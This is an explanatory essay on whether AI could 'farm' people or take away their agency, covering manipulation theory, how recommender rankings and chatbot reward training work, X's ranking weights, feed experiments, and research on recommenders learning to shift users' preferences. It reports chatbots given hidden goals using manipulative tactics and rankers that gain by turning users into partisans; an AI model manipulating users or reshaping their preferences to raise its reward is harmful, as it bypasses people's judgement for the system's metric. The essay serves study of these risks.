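# Whether AI could farm people or take away their agency by manipulation

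## The three claims and the words they use

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will treat humans as farmers treat livestock. This fear contains three claims. The farming claim is a prediction that AI systems, or the people who run them, will keep people in managed conditions to extract something from them, such as attention, data, labour or approval. The agency claim is that AI takes away people's control over their own lives by shaping what they attend to, want and believe. The captivity claim is that people already live in prisons of their own minds, with or without AI.

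Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, though it is easy to slide from one to the next. A labour camp farms its inmates without changing their beliefs. They know who holds them and would leave if they could, so a machine that ran such a camp would need fences but no manipulation. People can also lose agency without being farmed. In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari, a historian, says that after a couple of years of following Google Maps, people no longer have a gut instinct for where to go. The loss would be the same if a charity ran the maps and collected nothing. And minds can be captive without AI. Propaganda is much older than computing, and the novelist Aldous Huxley described the psychological captive, who is free in body but thinks as others want without knowing it, decades before the first recommender system.

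Evidence for one claim supports another only with an extra argument. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions is relevant to agency, but it is relevant to farming only if someone also shows who keeps the people and what the keeper takes from them.

### The livestock comparison

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, dated 13 June and sent to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, claimed that machines evolve much as animals do, but are selected for their usefulness to people. The letter is partly a joke, but its reasoning about farming is careful. Butler argued that people on the whole treat their animals kindly because they depend on them. Machines would likewise treat people kindly, and could not slaughter them as people slaughter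 sheep, because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. This dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. Despite the kindness he expected, Butler ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and wrote that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. His satirical novel *Erewhon*, published nine years later, returns to the comparison in a passage that calls such a future dishonourable, even though many people expect to be better off in it.

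In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that people would survive at the computers' sufferance and that, with luck, "they might decide to keep us as pets" (quoted in Sparrow 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). Unlike a farmer, a pet's owner feeds the animal but gets nothing from it to sell. Minsky's prediction therefore describes computers keeping people without taking a product from them to sell, which is not farming proper, however objectionable it may be otherwise.

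The comparison to cows comes from Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which likens users of digital services to dairy cattle. The Dublin Review of Books' *The Future's Bovine* (2018) recounts his argument that farmers have bred tame cows that give huge quantities of milk but are otherwise inferior to their wild ancestors, and that society is now producing tame humans who give large amounts of data. He worries at least as much about what the taming does to people as about who benefits from their data.

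The most recent image, "human fracking", doesn't involve animals. It refers to the business of holding people at their screens and selling their attention to advertisers. Friends of Attention's *Machinic Attention and Its Adversaries* (2026), the manifesto of a coalition of artists, activists and writers, uses the phrase and refers readers to a *New York Times* article of November 2023 by D. Graham Burnett, Alyssa Loh and Peter Schmidt. Futurism's *Tech Corporations Engaging in “Human Fracking”* quotes Burnett's explanation that technology companies pump endless content into people's faces to force up attention they can sell, much as oil companies pump detergent into the ground at high pressure to force up a little oil. Burnett and Schmidt's *How AI Fracks Our Minds* (2026) has since applied the phrase to AI. The image fits extraction well but keeping badly, because shale, unlike livestock,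 doesn't need to be fed or fenced in.

None of these comparisons is evidence that people will be farmed. They also differ on who the farmer is. Butler and Minsky put the machines in charge. Harari and the critics of fracking mostly mean companies and governments that use software on people. That is a claim about human power, and it could be true even if no machine had aims of its own.

### Agency, persuasion and manipulation

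Agency is the capacity to form one's own beliefs and aims for reasons one can examine, and to act on them with effect. A person can lose either part and keep the other. A prisoner may have clear views but be unable to act on them. A voter who believes a forged video can still act freely enough, but for a reason they would reject if they examined it.

Everyone's mind is subject to outside influence, but someone whose desires have causes can still examine reasons, and can do so more or less well. They therefore have agency, as defined above, and could lose it. In the Nautilus interview, Harari calls free will a myth on the grounds that nature and culture shape people's desires in ways beyond their control. If that ruled out agency, people would have none for AI to take away, but this definition doesn't require desires to be free of such influence.

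Persuasion is changing a belief or a choice by communication. It is rational when it works by giving honest reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually without the person's awareness. The study distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which rearranges the setting in which a person chooses. It treats deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

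Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. One influential answer is that the influence is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) attributes the best-known version of this view to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that the target is not conscious of the influence and could not easily become so. Other writers focus on the weakness being exploited. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in chatbots, defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, which a manipulator can do openly. On a third account, the manipulator uses whatever works and is indifferent to whether it gives the target a good reason. Even a true statement can then be manipulative, if the speaker would just as readily have used a false one.

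Suppose a mother tells her grown son that, after everything she has done for him, he could at least come home for the holidays. On the hidden-influence account, she is not manipulating him, because he knows exactly what she is doing. On the exploitation account, she is manipulating him if she is taking advantage of his inability to bear guilt. On the indifference account, it depends on what she cares about. If he really has neglected her and she wants him to see it, guilt is the right response and she has given him a reason. But she is manipulating him if she would make the same speech to a son who visited every month.

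People ordinarily call guilt trips manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them, along with nagging and peer pressure, as a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. One repair is to require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, but this still excludes a mother who makes both her intention and her guilt-tripping obvious.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation, for several reasons. The word covers tactics ranging from charm to making someone doubt their own judgement, and some philosophers doubt that any definition fits them all. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples seriously undermine the accounts based on hidden influence and on bypassing reason. It also criticises the leading alternative, that manipulation is a kind of trickery. A broader definition, which counted all influence other than reasoned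 argument or force as manipulation, would make most of the influence people have on one another wrong if manipulation were always wrong.

Some cases divide people even when they agree on the facts. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to say one of them first. Defenders of such nudges infer that deliberately choosing the helpful wording cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The same dispute arises over social media feeds, where some post has to come first, but it does not follow that every way of choosing it is innocent.

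Defining manipulation by intention raises another problem, perhaps the most serious one for AI. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, which defines manipulative acts by what the influencer intends. If software has no intentions, then on such an account it cannot manipulate anyone by itself, whatever its effect on them. A definition based on how an influence affects a person's judgement avoids the question of what, if anything, a machine intends.

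AI researchers mostly choose a definition of manipulation they can measure, but their definitions differ. *CogManip* (2026), a test of chatbots in long conversations, requires manipulation to be covert and strategic, and sorts it into 15 strategies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hidden aims (such as selling an upgrade or keeping the user in the conversation), exploiting vulnerabilities and targeting individuals as features of manipulation, but does not require all three at once. Two studies can therefore both report how often a chatbot manipulates but count different things.

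Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Any attempt at manipulation does process harm, because it fails to respect the target's judgement. Manipulation does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the target worse off. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it does not cover most failed attempts. To estimate outcomes, the DeepMind researchers measure how far people's beliefs and choices move. They call the result persuasive efficacy, since both honest and manipulative arguments may have contributed. A shift in opinion therefore does not by itself show that anyone was manipulated.

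### How recommender systems and chatbots learn

Two kinds of software matter most for the agency claim. Engineers train both on a reward, a number that the training process is meant to maximize.

A recommender system selects and orders the items each user sees in a feed, shop or video service. A typical system first narrows perhaps millions of items to a few hundred that resemble what this user, or similar users, chose before. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch, reply to or share each one, and the company decides how many points each action is worth. If a click is worth 1 point and a reply 10, a post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so it goes higher in the feed even though users are less likely to click on it. The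 system logs what the user does next, and the log becomes training data for better estimates. Some companies also use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in which the reward can add up over a whole session or longer. The system can then learn to show an item now because it makes the user more likely to return tomorrow. Engagement optimisation means choosing items to maximise this kind of measured use. The score reflects whether people were glad of what they saw only if the company measures that and includes it in the score.

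A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. The developers then train it on sample answers and, in the standard method, ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They use these comparisons to build a second program, the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward instead, and some developers use AI raters or users'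 thumbs-up ratings. A reward based on approval measures what someone liked when they read the answer. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right, the training cannot favour the correct one.

Neither case requires anyone to write an instruction to manipulate. If a manipulative tactic raises the number, training can make the tactic more common, even if no one at the company has noticed.

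### Three possible manipulators

The manipulator could be a company using AI on its customers, a person using AI on other people, or an AI system pursuing its own aim. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides risks in a related way. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under risks to society as a whole.

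The relevant evidence against a company is about what it chose to reward, what it knew, and what happens to users when the reward changes. Internal documents can help show the first two, and experiments that give some users a different feed can help show the third. To support the farming claim, the evidence would also have to show that people are in managed conditions they find hard to leave, and that the company takes a product from them.

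The evidence on people using AI to manipulate others includes experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds, and records of actual frauds and propaganda campaigns. The experiments show what a determined user could do, but only the records can show how often anyone does it and whether it works outside the laboratory.

An AI acting for itself is the hardest case to test, because an instruction or a reward for pleasing people can also make a system manipulative when it has no aim of its own. Akbulut and colleagues designed experiments that separate some of these possibilities. Across nine experiments, 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered questions of public policy, finance or health. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, and those in the experimental groups then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot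 that argued for one side. Afterwards, all participants gave their final view and faced choices with real consequences, including one that involved money. The researchers told some participants' chatbots to use particular manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. They gave other participants' chatbots only the hidden goal and told them not to invent facts or deceive. A control group read slanted information cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

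The condition with prescribed tactics imitates a malicious user or an unscrupulous company. The condition with only a goal measures how readily the model turns to manipulation without being told to. Because the researchers supplied that goal, the results are evidence about the means the model chooses, but not about whether it has aims of its own. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so counting suspect sentences in a transcript is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on the people who read them.

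Manipulation would be better evidence of an independent aim if it didn't help the system carry out any instruction and continued after developers had trained against it, even though it lowered the system's reward. That evidence would still need careful interpretation, because behavior left over from earlier training could look much the same.

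## How feeds are ranked for attention, and what that does to users

Most large platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies, rather than by date, an editor's judgement or what users say they want to see. The best-documented example is X, called Twitter until July 2023, the first major platform to publish the formula that turns these predictions into a ranking. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that X's system follows the same template as its competitors' systems.

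### From the pool of posts to the screen

When a user opens For You, X's default feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. According to the documentation of X's published code (X, 2026), these come mainly from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and a search for posts by strangers. The search converts the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a long list of numbers, and every post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the user's list by each post's, entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

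A neural network adapted from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. In May 2026 the list had 15 entries, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software combines the estimates in the weighted sum introduced earlier:

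score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. The software also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, and that the network learns this from users' past engagement.

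Engineers train the network on logs of users' responses. Narayanan argues that these logs matter more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. When someone replies to an insult to object to it, the logs gain another example of a person replying to an insult.

### What the weights reward

Twitter published its ranking weights on 31 March 2023 and soon revised them. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the first version counted a reply as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today reports a weight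 of 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. PostEverywhere, a marketing company that took its figures from Twitter's documentation, lists −74 for negative feedback, such as muting the author or asking to see less, and −369 for a report.

These 2023 weights are out of date, but they show how the formula works. The example below uses them, with invented probabilities, to rank a friend's holiday photo against a political insult.

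| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| **Score** | | | **0.331** | | **1.235** |

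The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the insult ranks higher because it is more likely to start an argument. If the chance of negative feedback on the insult rose from 0.5% to 2%, the negative weight would reduce its score to 0.125 and the photo would rank higher. The formula therefore favours posts that provoke a reply without provoking the user to mute anyone, whether or not they are offensive, and many hostile political posts do this.

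The insult's score is nearly four times the photo's, but this doesn't mean four times as many people will see it. Narayanan warns that scores can't be read that way, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to them.

X published new ranking code in January 2026, updated it in May and released a much larger version in August. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the August release includes the parameters that weigh the signals. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walk-through of the code produced with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, while a reply now has a weight of 5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. The reply weight is now 10 times the like weight, down from 27 times in the revised 2023 list. It rises to 20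 when the user and the poster follow each other.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The ratio is also misleading because rare actions need large weights to affect the total at all, according to a comment in the code.

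Time spent looking at a post now counts as well. In 2023 Narayanan noted with approval that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether a user paused on a tweet while scrolling. He thought that rewarding such involuntary behaviour would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 code adds 0.004 points per predicted second of viewing, whether or not the user is glad to have looked. The effect is small by itself, since ten seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like, on the raw arithmetic.

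Other parts of the code keep the feed from being ranked purely by engagement. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A further step gives up some of the total score to make the feed more varied.

Published weights are good evidence of what a company chose to reward, but not of how those rewards affect people. In 2023 Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, so outsiders couldn't find out why a given tweet had reached a given person. The 2026 release goes further. X's head of product told TechCrunch, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, and outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Even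 with a perfect copy, researchers would need experiments to find out how users react.

### What engagement ranking selects

The riots in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024 show why it is hard to determine a ranking algorithm's effects from its code. On 29 July a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport. Accounts on X and elsewhere falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum-seeker, and mobs then attacked mosques and asylum accommodation in several towns. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's recommender system, argues from the published algorithm that engagement ranking played a central role in spreading the falsehoods. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder.

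The posts plausibly contributed, but that doesn't settle what the ranking contributed. The claims spread on every platform, and X had also cut its safety staff and reinstated banned accounts since late 2022. Isolating the ranking's effect requires comparing the feed people got with the feed they would have got under another ranking rule.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. Between 11 and 27 February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, which a browser extension hid from view, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in shuffled order, without being told which was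 which. They judged what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its slant, its hostility to the other side and their own view of that side after reading it.

The biggest difference was in anger, which was 0.47 standard deviations (SD) higher in tweets chosen by the engagement ranking than in the chronological set. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an increase of that size would lift an average tweet above about 68% of the chronological tweets. Partisanship and hostility to the other side were each 0.24 SD higher. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement tweets (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). They also reported more of all four emotions the study measured (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety). The researchers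 had expected the engagement feed to leave people happier and calmer, since platforms want users to come back.

These results alone do not show that the ranking works against users, because someone who follows quarrelsome accounts may enjoy the quarrels and want more of them. But participants also rated what they wanted to see, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking had picked. A third feed, built from the tweets each person said they valued most, contained less anger and less hostility to opponents. Its drawback is that it may also have favoured posts that people already agreed with.

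Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study of X with similar results. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each user's two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people seek out posts they agree with but also react to posts that offend them, and the ranking responds to both by showing more posts like them.

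In the previous section's terms, this is some evidence, but not proof, of influence that exploits people's judgement instead of engaging it. A person can want to read their opponents without enjoying it or sharing their values. Milli and colleagues also measured feelings immediately after reading, so their audit doesn't show whether the extra hostility lasts.

### Whether a different feed changes people's politics

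To find lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for a while and see whether their attitudes change. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly moved some consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The chronological feed did not measurably affect their political knowledge or their polarisation, either on issues or in feelings about the other party.

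*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X during the 2024 American campaign. The researchers' browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, then moved them down in some participants' feeds and up in others'. People who saw fewer of these posts became slightly warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became slightly colder. The researchers did not need X's permission, which makes this kind of test much easier to repeat.

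In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for several weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way produced no comparable move back. The researchers attribute this difference to the algorithm's promotion of conservative activists, whom some users started following and kept following after the algorithm was switched off.

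The old worry about YouTube was that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extremism. Milli and colleagues point out that later research found many viewers reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests these viewers were looking for such channels. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave some participants recommendations slanted to one side of an issue. The slant affected what participants watched but had little effect on their opinions.

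Differences in what each experiment changed explain much of the apparent disagreement between these results. A chronological feed removes the whole ranking system. On Facebook, this reduced incivility but raised the share of untrustworthy sources, and effects like these could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts and measured the attitude those posts are most likely to affect, so it is not surprising that they found a change where the broader test found none.

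The feed users start with also matters. Nearly everyone in the Facebook and Instagram experiment had been using a ranked feed for years. If ranking affects users partly by changing whom they follow, then removing it for a few months leaves most of that effect in place. The results of Gauthier and colleagues fit this explanation, so a null result from switching an algorithm off is weak evidence that switching it on had no effect. Users can also choose the chronological feed and still see posts from accounts that the algorithm led them to follow.

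A third difference is the platform. X is more political than Instagram, and its ranking changed under a new owner, so a result from one company's feed in 2020 may not apply to another's in 2023, let alone to the systems of 2026. The YouTube experiments are also limited because a few slanted videos are little exposure compared with years of viewing.

All of these experiments also miss effects that reach everyone, because they change the feeds of only some scattered individuals. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because anger gets reach, both groups in the experiment read those posts, and comparing the groups will not reveal the effect. Finding it would require changing the ranking for whole communities, which only a platform could do.

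The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that a small average effect would be expected if most people were unaffected and a few were badly hurt. It gives the example of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in Britain who died from self-harm. In her last six months, platforms served her more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide, including some she had not looked for. The inquest concluded that she had been suffering from the negative effects of online content.

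The complaint is fair, and a case like this shows what a system that matches content to past behaviour can deliver to a child in distress. But an average could hide serious harm or very little harm. The Centre says the platforms hold the detailed data that would settle the question, and that they withhold it while citing the inconclusive public research in court. That is a good argument for access to the data, but not for assuming what the data would show for the general population.

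James Williams, a former Google strategist turned philosopher, rejected the demand for such evidence. In *Freedom of Attention* (2018), he argued that the attention economy serves goals its users do not share, and called the resulting relationship "attentional serfdom". He thought the technology changed too fast and its users varied too much for most rigorous research to be feasible, and compared demanding randomised trials to asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns.

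Researchers have since run the trials, and the results are more mixed than the image of an approaching army suggests. Williams's moral point still partly holds, because people can object to a design that works against them before anyone has measured any harm. But whether feeds work against their users is a factual question, and most users return voluntarily every day.

### Whether people use feeds against their own wishes

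Economists usually answer complaints about attention by saying that people's choices show their preferences. If users keep scrolling, the feed must be worth more to them than anything else they could be doing. Nobody forces them to open the app, and on Twitter they could even switch to the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. On this view, critics who say users don't really want their feeds are replacing users' tastes with their own.

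The reply is worth taking seriously because survey answers are also unreliable. Someone may tell a researcher that they want long articles on pension reform but be much happier with dog videos. A better test would have people back their stated wishes with actions or money.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some smartphone users a tool for limiting their own future use of social media and other tempting apps. Many set limits, and their use fell. People who already used these apps exactly as much as they wished would have had no reason to restrict themselves. The researchers also paid some participants to cut back for a time, and these people still used the apps less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if using them builds a habit. The researchers concluded that self-control problems account for a substantial part of the time people spend on social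 media.

This weakens the argument from revealed preference, because the same person reveals both a preference for scrolling now and a wish to scroll less tomorrow. Anyone who counts only the scrolling as genuine needs a reason to trust the impulse over the plan. However, the limits reduced people's use without ending it, so most of the participants apparently wanted a good deal of what they were getting.

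The feed's design plausibly makes plans to limit use harder to keep. The Centre for Future Generations explains that endless scrolling and autoplay remove natural stopping points, and that good posts appear at unpredictable intervals, which is especially effective at forming habits. The experiment on self-imposed limits doesn't separate the effects of these features from the pull of friends and news, so it doesn't show how much of the problem is due to ranking.

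For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for several weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and reported slightly higher well-being. They also knew less about current events and held less polarised views on policy. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the comparison group did, perhaps because the break had taught them something about their own tastes.

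Even so, participants wanted considerable sums to stay off Facebook, including those who had just tried it. Facebook gave them something they valued, and staying away improved their well-being only slightly. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that users are helpless, or with the idea that daily use measures how good a product is for the person using it. Deactivation removes messages, groups and invitations along with the feed, so the experiment measures the value of the whole service rather than the value of its ranking.

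People's use of a platform can also be a misleading sign of how much they value it, even when weak willpower isn't the cause. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American university students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month while their fellow students stayed on. On average, the students wanted to be paid. But many were willing to pay to have nearly everyone at their university, themselves included, leave the platform.

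An invented example shows how both answers can be sincere. Suppose a month in which nobody uses the platform is worth $0 to a student. Using it along with everyone else is worth −$20, because of the time it takes and the comparisons with other people. Being the only one off it is worth −$70, because the student misses parties and jokes. Each student then rationally stays, but would pay up to $20 a month for the platform to vanish. An economist who asked only how much a student would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stayed would value the platform at $50 a month, the difference between −$20 and −$70.

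So the argument from revealed preference holds only in a weaker form. Regular use is good evidence that, when people pick up the phone, they prefer having the platform to being the only one without it, but poor evidence that they endorse the time they spend on it, like how the company ranks posts, or are glad the platform exists.

The students' situation also shows why people who dislike a feed may find it hard to leave. A student who left alone would miss out because their friends are still on the platform, and those friends stay because they don't want to miss out either. A better ranking might make the students' time there more pleasant, and stronger willpower might shorten it, but neither would solve this problem.

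## How a system can learn to change the people it serves

A ranking system can get more clicks by finding items that suit its users better, or by changing them into people who click more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will change its users. He writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," since it is easier to supply predictable users with items they will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes this passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks for evidence.

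Researchers call the effect an induced preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system that serves them. It would be the closest software comes to Harari's picture of breeding tame cows, in which changing the animal raises the yield.

Russell's argument requires that what people see affects their tastes, that some tastes produce more clicks than others, and that the software's training gives today's item some credit for tomorrow's clicks. Predictability helps only when it lets the system find an item that the user will click on, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing.

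### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A news app shows one item at a time and earns one point per click. A curious user clicks on balanced items with probability 0.30 and on outrage items with probability 0.25. Each outrage item has a 0.1 chance of turning a curious user permanently into a partisan. Partisans click on outrage items with probability 0.70.

A ranker that maximises only the next click shows the curious user balanced items, because 0.30 is more than 0.25. The user stays curious.

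A far-sighted ranker maximises the total of present and future clicks, but multiplies each future click by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step until it occurs. With γ = 0.95, a click on the next item counts as 0.95 of a click now, and a click on the one after that as about 0.90. A constant click rate r that continues forever is worth r / (1 − γ). Showing balanced items is therefore worth 0.30 / 0.05 = 6.0, and showing a partisan only outrage is worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14.0.

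Let V be the value of showing outrage to a curious user until they convert, and afterwards. The first item earns 0.25 on average. The user is then partisan with probability 0.1 and still curious with probability 0.9, so

V = 0.25 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 14.0 + 0.9 × V)

which gives V ≈ 10.9. Converting the user is worth nearly twice as much as leaving them alone.

| Discount factor | Value of balanced items | Value of outrage items | Better choice |
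|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Balanced |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Balanced |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.89 | Outrage |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 10.9 | Outrage |

Showing a single outrage item loses 0.05 clicks now but has a 0.1 chance of raising the click rate by 0.40 on every later item, for an expected gain of 0.04 × γ / (1 − γ). The ranker's choice switches where the loss and gain are equal, at γ = 5/9, or about 0.56. At that discount factor, all future items together count for only 1.25 times as much as the present one, so the switch requires very little looking ahead.

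This result depends on the numbers chosen. If an outrage item converted only one curious user in a thousand, the switch would come at a γ of about 0.992 instead. If every outrage item also risked making the user, curious or partisan, quit the app for good, then at γ = 0.95 a risk above about 3.3% would make balanced items the better choice again. Whether converting users is the better strategy therefore depends on the particular audience. The calculation does not include whether the user is better off as a partisan.

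A short-sighted ranker can also turn users into partisans by accident, even though it never gives up immediate clicks in order to change them. Suppose it shows an outrage item once in every 100 to test the user's tastes. After 1,000 items, about 63% of users will have converted, and the ranker will then show them outrage because that gets the next click.

### Incentives that depend on the training method

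A system trained only to get the next click can still learn to change its users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such changes can be good, as when a collision warning makes collisions rarer. An incentive to cause them is hidden if the algorithm doesn't act on it, but a seemingly harmless change to the training can make the algorithm start doing so.

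Their simplest demonstration is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round but takes a full point off the next one. A program trained only on the current round should always defect. The researchers want it to defect, because cooperating stands for investing in a changed future. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

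The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. When the population was large, the programs often cooperated. Each copy's own training still counted only the current round, but copies that had happened to cooperate earlier were now scoring better, so the outer loop kept them.

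Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service, in which showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic and affected whether they came back. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner. Readers' interests also drifted faster and further once accuracy passed about 60%, but below that, the outer loop was associated with less drift. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selecting among recommenders can strengthen such drift, not that real readers drift this way. As a remedy, they tried moving each program between groups of users so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

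Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that explicitly plan ahead. In their causal model, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. They call user tampering learnable if the system can earn more reward by acting through this chain. By their test, a particular system has learned it if the system ever recommends something that it wouldn't have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

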